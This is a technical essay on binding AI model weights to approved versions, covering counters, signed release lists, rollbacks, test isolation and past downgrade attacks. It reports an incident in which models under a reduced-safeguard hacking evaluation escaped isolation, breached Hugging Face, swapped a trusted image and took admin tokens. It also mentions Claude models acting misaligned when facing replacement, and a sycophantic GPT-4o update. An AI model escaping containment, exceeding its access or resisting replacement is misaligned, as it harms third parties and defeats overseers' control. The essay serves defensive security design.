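PALÆMON keeps a version number v in its database and compares it with a hardware counter c, which it changes only at start-up. If v and c differ when the service starts, it exits. Otherwise, it raises c by one and checks that the result is exactly v + 1, since a higher value would mean that another copy is running. It updates v to match c only during an orderly shutdown. For example, if v and c are both 7 at the start, c is 8 for the rest of the run. A copy of the database taken during the run still has v = 7, so the service can never start from that copy.

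A real crash leaves the same mismatch, so PALÆMON treats every crash as an attack. Gregor and colleagues accept this because they expect well-run machines with backup power and a second instance ready to take over. For the 800 GB model, a crashed key service would stop new servers from starting, while servers that already had version 3's key would keep running. That seems acceptable, as long as the second instance has its own counter and an up-to-date policy.

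### Counters in hardware

Hardware counters are slow and wear out. Matetic and colleagues found that, on early SGX machines, incrementing a counter took 80 to 250 milliseconds and reading one took 60 to 140. The memory became unusable after about 1.05 million writes. A program that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would reach that limit in about three days, or in two years if it updated every minute. Niu and colleagues report that a TPM counter takes about 97 milliseconds to increment and 35 to read, and that the type of memory it uses lasts for 0.3 to 1.4 million writes.

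These limits rule out hardware counters for a busy payment system, but they hardly matter for a list of approved models. At ten policy changes a day, 1.05 million writes would last about 288 years and 0.3 million about 82. A developer would reach the limits only by raising the counter for every key request or log entry.

The limited availability of hardware counters is a bigger problem than their slowness. Burke and colleagues note that early SGX hardware included trusted counters, but newer TEEs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV do not, so a developer has to add a TPM, a separate hardware security module or a counter service. On a cloud machine, the TPM may be software that keeps its contents in a file stored by the provider. If the provider can restore earlier copies of both that file and the policy, the two will match and the check will pass.

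A counter can also disappear. On the machines that Matetic and colleagues tested, reinstalling the platform software or removing the main board's battery deleted every counter. The key service therefore has to treat a missing counter as a failure. If it created a new one starting at zero and accepted whatever state it found, someone could easily bring back version 2 by deleting the counter.

One-way fuses are tiny parts of a chip that software can burn but never restore. RS-Key's *Anti-rollback*, the documentation of a small open-source project for security keys, explains how they work on one inexpensive chip. The chip has a row of 48 fuses, and the number burned is the lowest software version it will start. When it starts a higher version, it immediately burns more fuses to match that version's number.

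A developer who burned one of the 48 steps for every fortnightly loader release would run out in 96 weeks. RS-Key recommends burning a step only when an old release has a flaw that an attacker could exploit in practice, since a single step then blocks every earlier release. It also warns that a fixed release with the same number as the faulty one gives no protection. Accidentally starting a signed release numbered 48 would be a worse mistake, because that one release would use up all the remaining steps.

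Each chip also has its own count, so a new server arrives with no fuses burned and will start any old loader signed with a key it trusts. RS-Key addresses this by giving a new device a new signing key and never installing the old one, so old software fails the signature check. A developer adding servers to a fleet could do the same, or set the minimum version on each machine before it joins.

Fuses suit firmware and perhaps the loader, where nobody should need the faulty release again. They are a poor way to retire a model, because burning a fuse is permanent and the developer may need version 2 back in an emergency.

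### Counters shared between machines

Several machines can keep a counter together, so the count isn't lost if one machine loses its memory. In ROTE, a system built by Matetic and colleagues, a program sends a new counter value to TEEs on several other machines whenever it changes its state. When the program restarts, it retrieves the latest value from them and compares it with the value in its saved file.

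The group needs n = f + 2u + 1 machines to tolerate f compromised ones and u that are unreachable. The reason is that every write and every read has to succeed with u machines missing, so each one reaches n − u = f + u + 1 machines. Any two groups of that size overlap in at least

2(f + u + 1) − (f + 2u + 1) = f + 1

machines. At most f of these are compromised, so at least one honest machine that saw the last write also takes part in the next read. For f = 1 and u = 1 the group needs four machines, and each operation needs three of them.

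On a local network, ROTE updated a counter in 1 to 2 milliseconds, far faster than the hardware counters. Niu and colleagues report that their system, Narrator, handled about 6,000 updates per second with five machines and a delay of 3 to 8 milliseconds. Burke and colleagues list Nimble, another service of this kind, among the systems that seal state with a counter value.

ROTE's security is disputed. Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker must reset every machine in the group to its initial state to violate integrity. Niu and colleagues say they found a flaw in how ROTE machines rejoin after a restart, which lets an attacker roll back or fork the protected program, and they fixed it in Narrator. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023) argues that ROTE needs 3f + 1 machines to be both safe and able to make progress. ROTE's own formula gives the same number when f and u are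 equal, so a developer who wants to tolerate one fault of each kind should plan for at least four machines. The restart flaw is the more worrying criticism because these systems are supposed to help during restarts.

Matetic and colleagues acknowledge that resetting the whole group defeats the protection. An attacker, a power cut, or an automatic update that replaces every machine in one evening might cause such a reset. Spreading the group over several sites makes this less likely. It also slows each counter update, but this matters little for a policy that changes a few times a day. A replicated counter mainly makes sense for a developer who already runs the key service in several places. With a single key service, a TPM or hardware security module is easier to maintain.

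A counter, whether shared or local, does not protect information kept outside the sealed state. Burke and colleagues describe an administrator who needs to restore an earlier release and looks up the available ones in a separate list. An attacker who controls storage can replace that list with an old copy whose seal is still valid, and so offer a release the developer has since withdrawn. The list of versions that may still be restored therefore has to be part of the state that the counter protects.

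### Version numbers, expiry dates and snapshots

A counter protects the key service's own files. But a developer with data centres in several regions may also send a signed list of approved production manifests to a key service in each one, and an attacker on the network could replace or block that list. Software distributors have the same problem with updates. The Update Framework is an open design for solving it, and its documentation lists several attacks that also apply to a model release.

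In a rollback attack, the attacker sends list 7, which still approves version 2, to a key service that already has list 8. The framework numbers every signed file, and the receiver rejects any number lower than the last one it accepted. This works only if the receiver stores that last number, so it still needs a counter. A newly installed key service has no stored number and would accept list 7.

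In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks list 8 and keeps sending list 7. List 7 passes the number check because the receiver has never received a higher-numbered list. The defence is to give each list an expiry date. Once list 7 expires, the receiver refuses it and stops releasing keys until it gets a newer list.

A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that were not meant to be used together. If the developer signs the list of manifests and the list of loaders separately, an attacker could pair today's manifest list with last month's loader list, bringing back a loader that keeps serving when the filter fails to start. The framework prevents this with a signed snapshot, a file that records the current version of every other file. Snapshot 8 might specify manifest list 8 and loader list 5, and a receiver holding it would refuse loader list 4. Within one release bundle, the manifest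 already prevents such mixing because it covers the weights and the filter together.

A timestamp file then identifies the current snapshot. The Update Framework's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains why the two files are separate. Receivers download the timestamp very often, so it should be small, and its key signs so often that it has to stay online, where thieves are more likely to reach it. The snapshot's key can stay offline. A thief with only the timestamp key can keep receivers on an old snapshot for a while by renewing the old timestamp, but cannot sign a new snapshot.

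Version numbers also make a new attack possible. If someone gets a receiver to accept a list with an extremely high number, the receiver will reject every later list as a rollback. The Update Framework is designed to prevent this as well. In a model service, this attack would cause an outage rather than bring back version 2, unless the attacker's list itself approved version 2.

Developers also need to test that the version checks work. AVID (2026), a database of flaws that affect AI systems, includes one in go-tuf, a Go implementation of The Update Framework. For every role except the root, the program compared each new version number with zero instead of with the last number it had accepted, so the check always passed. Version 0.3.0 fixed the fault. Normal updates would never have revealed it, because their version numbers increase. A developer should therefore send each key service an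 old but correctly signed list and confirm that the service rejects it.

### How long a 24-hour expiry leaves open

Suppose each list is valid for 24 hours and the developer signs a new one every 24 hours. The developer retires version 2, but an attacker holds the last list that approved it and blocks all newer ones. The attacker can keep using version 2 until that list expires. On average this is 12 hours after the retirement, but it ranges from almost 24 hours, if the developer had just signed the list, to almost none, if the next signing was about to happen.

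In general, if lists last L hours and the developer signs a new one every s hours, the exposure is between L − s and L hours, with an average of L − s/2. Signing more often without shortening the lifetime increases the average exposure, because the attacker always has a fairly new copy. But it gives the developer more time to repair a broken signing system, since the last list stays valid for another L − s hours after a missed signing.

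| Lifetime of a list | New list every | Exposure after a retirement | Average | Time to fix a missed signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 0 to 24 hours | 12 hours | None |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23.5 hours | 23 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 50 to 60 minutes | 55 minutes | 50 minutes |

These figures cover only the release of new keys. A server that gets version 2's key in the last minute can keep serving until something stops it. If servers check their approval only at start-up and restart once a day, the total exposure can reach 48 hours. An hourly check reduces that to about 25 hours.

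Expiry also relies on an accurate clock. An attacker who can set a key service's clock back by a week can keep using last week's list, so the service should get its time from a source that its host does not control. Receivers that can reach the developer's main key service can instead request the current list number from it, with a nonce so that an old reply cannot be reused.

Engineers disagree about whether expiry is worthwhile. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular renewals "by far the most controversial part" of the framework and describes the threat they address as fairly narrow. If a developer adopts them, a broken signing system will eventually stop new servers from starting. A day of exposure may be acceptable when retiring version 2, which has safety training and an early filter. It is hard to defend when removing a mistaken approval of version 1, where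 the one-hour lifetime looks better despite the extra outages it may cause.

### Destroying a key or keeping the model

Destroying the key encryption key is attractive because it makes even forgotten copies unreadable. For example, nobody can decrypt a backup of version 2 left in an old storage account once the last copy of its key is gone. Disabling the key is easier to reverse, both for the developer and for an attacker who gains an administrator's rights.

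But developers have reasons to keep old models. Someone investigating a harmful answer from last year may need the exact version that gave it. Researchers compare models across generations, and a developer may have promised to keep its old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) says that retiring a model has costs even when its replacement is better. One concern is safety, because in tests some Claude models took misaligned actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also mentions limits on research, users who value a particular model, and the possible welfare of the models. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

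Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model deployed from then on for "significant internal use", for at least as long as the company exists. Destroying the only key to such a model would break that promise, as would deleting the weights.

The developer can keep the weights without letting production servers decrypt them, which makes the conflict smaller than it looks. The developer can decrypt version 2 inside a TEE, check it against its manifest, and encrypt it again with a new data key. The developer then wraps that data key with an archive key held in a separate, normally offline key service. Cached copies of the old data key cannot decrypt the archive.

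The developer should destroy the production key only after restoring the archived copy and checking its digest, because a mistake found later could not be fixed. The archive key should not be sealed to one processor, since the promise to preserve the model could run for decades and the archive has to outlast the hardware. Several people in different places should hold backups of the key, perhaps split so that none of them can use it alone. Each backup reduces the risk of losing the model but makes it slightly easier to steal.

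Version 1 is the harder case. It was never released to the public, but testers may have used it enough for a promise like Anthropic's to cover it, though what counts as "significant" use is debatable. Destroying it also offers limited protection. Refusal training is easy to undo, as Dombrowski and colleagues showed, so a thief who gets version 3's weights can probably make something close to version 1. For the same reason, testers could replace a destroyed helpful-only version fairly easily. Nobody could exactly recreate a checkpoint from before safety training using the finished model, however, so destroying one would be a loss for researchers who study what safety training changes.

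If no promise or research project requires version 1, destroying its key is reasonable. Otherwise, an offline archive gives most of the same protection against accidental deployment. It protects less well against a determined thief, who might get the archive key.

### Copies that were never encrypted

Destroying a key has no effect on unencrypted copies of the weights. The training system may have written version 1 to disk before anyone encrypted it. A tester may have copied it to a research machine, or a crashed server may have saved part of its memory to a file. Anyone who finds a complete copy can run it without contacting the key service.

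The developer can search storage for files whose digests match version 1's manifest, but this misses quantized copies and copies split into files of a different size. Searching for very large files and comparing them with the model inventory would catch more, but it would miss a small helpful-only adapter.

A production server that requires an approved manifest still will not load an unencrypted copy of version 1. But the copy could run on machines that don't check for a manifest, such as an internet-connected research cluster or a thief's own servers. The developer can limit such copies by encrypting each checkpoint as it is saved during training and by letting testers send requests to version 1 without giving them the file.

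## Returning to a previous version in an emergency, and running unsafeguarded versions for tests

A forward-only rule, which lets production move to a newer version but never back to an older one, can make a service less safe. A developer that has retired version 2 and then finds a fault in version 3 must either take the whole service down or leave users on the faulty version until it has trained and tested a replacement. Engineers facing that choice may be tempted to switch off the version check, which would also allow version 1 to be deployed.

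### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new model was too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday 28 April it began moving everyone back to the previous GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

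OpenAI initially explained that several changes, each of which had looked good alone, had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Offline tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

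A forward-only rule would have allowed Sunday's change, which created a new release bundle, but blocked Monday's. The fault became clear only after two days of public use, so a developer should not destroy version 2's key in the week version 3 launches.

The old and new versions of GPT-4o were both in service during the withdrawal. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a post of 29 April by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that all free users were back on the old version and paid users would follow. A key service would have had to approve both versions during that time. This overlap is tolerable when the model being withdrawn flatters people. If version 3 were helping users build weapons, the developer should revoke its approval first and accept that part of the service will be down while servers load the earlier version.

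### Three ways back

Suppose version 3 has a serious fault and the developer must return to version 2 while keeping version 1 blocked. The developer could set the minimum allowed version low enough to keep a range of safe versions available, reissue version 2's weights in a new bundle, or permit a logged exception. The table shows which manifests the production system accepts at each stage.

| Design | Before the fault | During the emergency | Once a fix is ready |
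|---|---|---|---|
| Safe range | 2 and 3 | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Reissue | 3 | 4, made from version 2's weights and version 3's filter | 5 |
| Logged exception | 3 | 2, until the exception expires | 4 |

With a safe range, the minimum version stays at 2 while version 3 serves the public. This is the quickest way back, because an on-call engineer can load version 2 without changing any policy. But version 2 can also be loaded when there is no emergency, so anyone who can swap a stored file can bring back its early filter. And because a minimum has no upper limit, version 3 still passes after the switch, so a restored backup could return the faulty version to service. Defining the range as a list of exact manifests is safer, since the developer can then delete version 3's digest and leave version 2's.

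To reissue version 2, the developer puts its weights into a new release bundle with version 3's filter and system prompt, and signs the result as version 4. Production then accepts only version 4 and rejects versions 1, 2 and 3. Version numbers still only increase, so minimum versions and counters work as usual.

Nobody has tested version 2's weights with version 3's filter, so the developer should build and test this bundle when version 3 launches, encrypt it under its own data key, and leave it unapproved. In an emergency, the bundle then needs only two approvers' signatures. The spare bundle takes up another 800 GB of storage, which is cheap by comparison. It won't help if the fault lies in version 3's filter, because version 4 would have the same fault. A cautious developer might prepare a second spare with version 3's weights and the older filter.

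A logged exception lets production run version 2 unchanged for a limited time. The exception should give the digest of version 2's manifest, the reason, the people who approved it and an expiry date. It must not be a general override, because if it made the key service ignore the minimum version for a day, version 1 could run as well.

A week is probably a more realistic limit for the exception than 24 hours, with the option of ending it early. OpenAI's withdrawal took about 24 hours, so a 24-hour exception would have expired at roughly the moment the last servers switched over, and any server that restarted afterwards would have failed to get its key. The old filter remains the main drawback, and the log records a bad exception but does not prevent it.

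For the 800 GB model, a reissued bundle prepared in advance looks best because it has the current filter and leaves no standing permission to load version 2. The exception is a reasonable fallback if that bundle fails too. A safe range is easier to defend when two versions have nearly the same safeguards, as the two GPT-4o versions may have had.

### How REBOUND records a rollback

Burke and colleagues built REBOUND, a system that treats a rollback as a new release with old contents and logs who ordered it. An isolated service called a reference monitor checks every requested change against the rules before carrying it out. Users and auditors can verify the monitor by attestation.

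The monitor keeps its records on ordinary storage that an attacker may control. A catalogue holds the digest of every version of every file, a registry holds named snapshots such as "stable", and a log holds the details of each request. Each of the three is a hash tree to which the monitor only adds entries. The monitor combines their roots into one digest,

R = H(catalogue root || registry root || log root),

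and seals R together with the current value of a monotonic counter. Before relying on any entry, it checks that the entry belongs to the current R.

Suppose the catalogue gained version 1 at counter value 2, version 2 at 5 and version 3 at 8, and the developer barred version 1 at 6. A rollback to version 2 goes like this:

1. The monitor logs the request, including who made it, the reason and the version now in use.
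2. It looks up the requested snapshot in the registry and finds the file versions that belong to it.
3. It checks the approvals and any time limits, and makes sure that no record bars the snapshot or version requested. A request for version 1 stops here.
4. It finds version 2's digests in the catalogue and verifies them against R.
5. It adds new catalogue entries at counter value 9, with version 2's digests and a pointer back to value 5.
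6. It logs the completed change, seals the new R with the value 9, saves it and raises the counter from 8 to 9.

Version 2 is now the newest entry in the catalogue. An auditor can follow the pointer to see where this entry came from, and can tell an ordered rollback from an attack. If the machine crashes partway through, the monitor raises the counter by two on recovery, which makes anything an attacker had prepared for the skipped value useless.

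To bar a version, the monitor adds a record called a tombstone, which includes the reason and the time. The version's entry stays in the catalogue, so an attacker can't remove the evidence of the ban by deleting a line. The developer may delete the version's files once the monitor has sealed the tombstone.

Tombstones do not block every way of bringing back an old model version. Barring a named snapshot does not bar the files in it, so the developer has to bar version 1's weights as well as any snapshot that contains them. A tombstone on a file also applies at only one counter value, so after the rollback above, a tombstone on version 2's weights at value 5 would leave the same weights eligible at value 9. An insider might also submit version 1's weights as an ordinary update, because the update steps that Burke and colleagues list do not compare new files with barred ones. A developer could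 close the last two gaps by barring a file's digest wherever it appears.

### The second-order rollback attack

Burke and colleagues use the term "second-order rollback attack" for an attack that gives an administrator an outdated list of releases to restore. Suppose that at counter value 4 the registry offered version 1 under the name "stable", because testers had nothing newer. During the emergency, an attacker who controls storage gives the administrator that old list, its genuine seal and version 1's files. The list, seal and files all match, and the administrator expects an old release to have an old seal, so the administrator restores "stable" and gets version 1.

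With REBOUND, the attack fails at the lookup. The old list does not match the R sealed at value 8, so the monitor rejects it before anyone can choose a version from it. The same R also covers the tombstone on version 1, so the attacker can't present a current list with an outdated set of bans.

An authorised insider is harder to stop. An administrator with sufficient rights can still order a rollback to any version without a tombstone, or put a tombstone on version 2, removing the only fallback. The log makes such an act impossible to hide. Burke and colleagues suggest further protection, such as requiring two of three approvers for each tombstone, but leave it to future work. They also do not say how an organisation should write its authorisation policy, which the conference's reviewers listed as a concern. Writing that policy is much of the difficulty for a model developer, because REBOUND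 will enforce even a policy that permits too much.

### What the GitLab tests measured

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND with GitLab CI, which builds and releases software automatically. They used three projects: SQLite, a database with about 300,000 lines of code; llama2.c, a program of about 3,000 lines for running language models; and a 10-line sample. Each release had between 5 and 25 files or other objects, and they ran each test ten times on cloud machines with AMD's memory protection.

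REBOUND added less than a second to building and releasing the two smaller projects. For SQLite, it added about 10 seconds to a process that took 220, or roughly 5%. A rollback took about 20 seconds, of which REBOUND accounted for less than one. Creating a snapshot, barring a version and auditing a file's history each took under 17 seconds.

The time per operation grows slowly as releases accumulate. After about 100 releases of 25 objects, each operation took 0.5 to 1 second per object, so a change to all 25 might take 12 to 25 seconds. Burke and colleagues attribute much of this to the software library they used for the hash trees.

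None of these tests involved an AI model's weights. llama2.c runs language models, but the test covered only its program code. In the storage test, each snapshot was about 100 MB, and version 3's weights are 8,000 times larger. The monitor handles only digests, so larger weights should barely change its work. REBOUND's few seconds add little to the time it takes to restart a fleet of servers and load the weights.

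The storage test also used a rule that kept only the ten most recent snapshots. A developer who copied this rule and changed the system prompt every week would bar the last snapshot of version 2 within about ten weeks, perhaps without noticing. The rule needs an exception for the chosen fallback. The key service also has to check the monitor before releasing a key, because otherwise the monitor's record of the right version has no effect.

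### Keeping test versions out of production

Some versions have to stay runnable even though production must never accept them. Evaluators test helpful-only versions, and models with their filters turned off, to find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed. OpenAI runs its hacking evaluations without the production filters for this reason, and uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Comparing a model with and without a filter also shows how much the filter helps. Anthropic measured the effect of its protections for browser agents this way.

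The developer in the example therefore needs to run version 1, and sometimes version 3 with its filter off. It gives each one a manifest marked "test". The label matters most for the unfiltered copy of version 3, because it has the same weights as the public model.

The developer should keep version 1's separate data key in a key service that production servers cannot reach. A separate key protects the unfiltered version 3 less, since the weights are already on the production servers, but it still lets the developer disable the test copy without interrupting the public service.

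The test key service should release keys only to machines set aside for tests, and the production load balancer should block user traffic to those machines. Their network should have no route to the internet or to the production key service. If a test needs outside software, staff can copy it in beforehand. A shared download service is more convenient, but it connects the test machines to a system outside the test.

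A tester who books three days gets an approval that expires after 72 hours. The server will still have the key after that, so a timer outside its control also has to shut it down. Someone outside the test team should approve each booking. Test approvers should sign with different keys from production approvers, and production should accept only the production keys. If somebody copies a test approval into the production policy by mistake, it will then fail the signature check.

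The developer can test the separation by trying to start both test bundles on a production machine. Each attempt should fail, even with a valid test approval.

### The Hugging Face incident

A test can follow all of these rules about versions and still harm people outside the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had deliberately run the models with weaker safeguards for the test.

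According to OpenAI's technical report, the models worked as agents in an environment without direct internet access. They found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages and used that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for answers to their test. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

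An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available with safeguards, also took part. Its agents ran without filters and with "reduced safeguards". OpenAI's first statement mentions "reduced cyber refusals", which could mean different weights, different instructions or both, and a manifest for each test would have shown which.

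The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal. In an evaluation it designed after the event, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's production system prompt and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during these tasks more than a hundredfold. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a separate analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

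Version-binding would not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI had chosen to run these models on these machines with fewer safeguards. The attestation would have matched the policy, and the key service would have released the key correctly. Version-binding controls which version a machine can load and has no effect on what the model does afterwards.

Containing the models depended on network isolation and on people stopping the test in time. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network activity to the same evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the agents' activity brought down the package service on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitoring of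 models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had covered these tests.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

Version-binding could have helped with smaller parts of the incident. Agents replaced a trusted program image in an internal cache with their own image under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the replacement. A machine that requested the image by digest rather than by name would have rejected the replacement automatically.

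Binding could also have made the clean-up more complete. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another checkpoint still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing their encryption keys. If every checkpoint had needed a key from one service, that service's log would have listed each machine that had loaded a checkpoint.

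The incident is also a reason to treat the model itself as a possible attacker on the key service. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters and obtained access tokens for the system that stores its secrets. A model under test that reached a key service with such rights could try to edit the release policy. Requiring two people to sign each policy change helps here too, because a stolen administrator token alone would not be enough to change the policy.

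## Downgrade attacks on other systems and what they show

Version-binding for AI models is too new to have much of a public track record, but personal computers and cloud servers have relied on its components (signatures, measurements and hardware keys) for years. Attackers and researchers have repeatedly got past these protections by bringing back older, genuine versions of software with flaws that the vendor had already fixed in newer ones.

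### BlackLotus and Windows Secure Boot

Under Secure Boot, a computer's firmware runs a bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, only if a trusted party signed it. The firmware also blocks any bootloader whose digest or signing certificate is on a forbidden list. For more than a decade, Microsoft signed all its Windows bootloaders under one certificate, issued in 2011.

In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in these bootloaders (CVE-2022-21894) that let an attacker get around Secure Boot. Updated computers received a repaired bootloader, but their firmware still accepted the old ones because the signatures were valid and Microsoft had not put the old files on the forbidden list.

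BlackLotus, malware on sale for $5,000 from October 2022, exploited this by bringing an old bootloader with it. *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (WeLiveSecurity, 2023), an analysis by the security company ESET, confirmed that the malware worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Some versions of its installer downloaded the old files from Microsoft's own public server, so deleting them from a victim's disk would not have helped. Code demonstrating the flaw had been public since August 2022, and ESET suspects the malware's developer adapted it.

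An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to install BlackLotus. Once it is installed, the attacker controls the machine before Windows starts and can switch off disk encryption and antivirus software. The malware registers its own signing key the first time it runs, so it doesn't need the old flaw again, and blocking the old bootloader afterwards does not clean an infected machine.

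### Why revocation took years

Microsoft first offered a way to block the old bootloaders in May 2023, 16 months after the fix, and administrators had to turn it on manually. Some vulnerable bootloaders still worked after this first attempt, according to *Windows Boot Applications allow the truncatememory*, a public write-up of the flaw.

One obstacle was the limited space on the forbidden list. Neodyme, a security company that studied these attacks, explains in *On Secure Boot, TPMs, SBAT, and downgrades* that the list usually has only 32 kB of storage, which Microsoft shares with every other vendor. An earlier incident in 2020, known as BootHole, added 150 digests and three certificates, which took up 10 kB and brought the list to almost 15 kB. At the same rate, the remaining 17 kB would hold roughly 250 more digests, while the seller of BlackLotus claimed the flaw affected hundreds of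 bootloaders. The standard had no way to forbid everything below a certain version.

Revocation also stops old installation disks, recovery drives and backups from working, because they contain old bootloaders. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) warns that some devices fail to update their revocation lists and that some virtual machines won't start afterwards. The change can't be undone while the device uses Secure Boot, even by reformatting the disk.

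In April 2024, Microsoft stopped trying to list every bad bootloader. It now asks administrators to install a bootloader signed under a 2023 certificate and then block the 2011 certificate, so that a single entry blocks everything signed under the old one. Microsoft plans to make this compulsory, with at least six months' notice. It had not announced a date by late August 2026, so if it gives that notice, enforcement cannot begin before late February 2027, more than five years after the original fix.

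Old bootloaders can still run after the certificate that signed them expires. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that the 2011 certificates began expiring in June 2026, but that devices without the 2023 ones continue to start normally. Those devices can no longer receive new revocation lists, which makes the old bootloaders harder to block.

Microsoft has also given its bootloader a security version number. When the bootloader starts, it compares its own number with one stored in the firmware and stops if its own is lower. This lets Microsoft retire many future releases with a single change. Bootloaders from before the feature existed don't contain the check, so the old certificate still has to be revoked to block them.

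Linux uses a similar scheme in which one program checks the number of the next before starting it. This is safer because an outdated program doesn't have to check itself. However, in August 2024, a Windows update raised the required numbers on computers that also had Linux installed, and Neodyme reports that some of those Linux systems then failed to start.

A model developer would repeat the BlackLotus error if it fixed a filter in version 3 and considered the problem solved while production still accepted version 2's release bundle. The release notes for the fix may even help an attacker if they describe what the old filter missed.

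The developer has an easier job than Microsoft, though, because it controls its own servers and can list the few approved manifests instead of every forbidden one. Any build whose manifest isn't listed is then rejected automatically, even if everyone has forgotten it exists.

The problem with recovery disks does apply here. If the image used to rebuild failed servers still contains the old loader, removing that loader's approval also breaks recovery. Engineers might discover this only during an outage, when they would have a strong reason to approve the old loader again. The developer should update the recovery image and check that a server starts from it before removing the old loader's approval.

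### BitLocker and the bitpixie flaw

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, is closer to the arrangement for model weights because it controls the release of a key. By default, the user enters no password before Windows starts. The computer's TPM releases the disk key if measurements of the start-up process match a stored policy.

The policy could check either of two registers. PCR 4 records the digest of the bootloader. PCR 7 records whether Secure Boot is on, which keys the firmware trusts or forbids, and which certificate signed the bootloader. An old bootloader and its replacement have different digests but the same signer, so

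PCR 4 (old) ≠ PCR 4 (new), but PCR 7 (old) = PCR 7 (new).

BitLocker's earlier policy included PCR 4. The current default instead uses PCR 7, together with PCR 11, which stops any program that runs after the bootloader from obtaining the key. Microsoft made the change so that routine updates would not lock people out of their disks. The current default is therefore a signer policy and has the weakness described earlier for key services, because it accepts every old bootloader signed under the same certificate.

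The "bitpixie" flaw, CVE-2023-21563, let attackers use that weakness to read the disk. In some circumstances, the old bootloader handed control to another program without wiping the disk key from memory. Microsoft fixed this in a test version of Windows in November 2022 and in older versions the following January. According to *bitlocker attacks*, a public catalogue of such flaws, a downgrade still worked where BitLocker relied on Secure Boot. Someone with a stolen laptop could start the old bootloader, the TPM would release the key to it as usual, and the thief could then read the disk without a password.

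PCR 11 did not help because the old bootloader was allowed to have the key. Once a TPM or key service releases a key, the key's safety depends on how the receiving program handles it.

In 2024, Microsoft tried binding the key to the exact bootloader by adding PCR 4 back to the default policy and converting existing machines. It withdrew the change a month later, in August, because incompatible firmware had sent some computers to the recovery screen, where users must type in a long backup key. Neodyme describes three remaining choices for anyone who wants better protection: requiring a PIN at start-up, switching to PCR 4 and accepting more recovery screens, or moving to the 2023 certificate and forbidding the old one.

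The 2011 certificate may still be causing problems. Xcitium's *BitUnlocker Bypasses BitLocker* (2026), a security vendor's blog post, describes a newer downgrade attack that also depends on bootloaders signed under it. The post is thin evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the earlier attacks. As long as a policy checks only who signed a bootloader, each flaw found in an old one puts the disk key at risk again.

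A model deployment would make the matching error if its key service released version 3's key to any loader the developer had signed. Suppose an old loader wrote part of its memory to an unprotected file when it crashed. An attacker could start that loader, let it obtain the key legitimately, and make it crash. The file might then contain the key, which would let the attacker decrypt version 3's weights on any machine.

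Exact matching may still be practical for model servers, even though Microsoft retreated from it. Microsoft had to predict measurements on millions of computers with firmware from many manufacturers, some of it faulty. A developer might have only a handful of server types, and can measure each new loader on all of them before adding its digest to the policy. If the prediction is wrong on one type, the new servers fail to get a key while the old ones keep running. That is inconvenient, but much better than releasing the key to a loader with a known leak.

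### AMD SEV and a key that outlived its firmware

Both Windows attacks need the old software to run on the victim's machine. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed that an attacker can sometimes run old software once on a different machine and keep using the information it exposes.

They studied an early version of AMD's SEV, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory to keep the cloud provider from reading it. A small security processor inside the chip handles the encryption and proves to the customer that it is active. Each chip has an endorsement key for this purpose, and AMD certifies the matching public key. On the first EPYC server chips, known as Naples, the security processor derived the endorsement key from a secret in the chip's fuses:

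K = KDF(S)

Here S is the fuse secret and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret into a key that doesn't reveal the secret. The formula does not include the firmware version, so the key stayed the same for the life of the chip.

AMD had fixed flaws that let an attacker run altered firmware on the security processor, but the chip would still install any older version that AMD had signed. Buhren and colleagues used one of these flaws to extract the endorsement keys of three chips. Reinstalling the fixed firmware did not invalidate the stolen keys.

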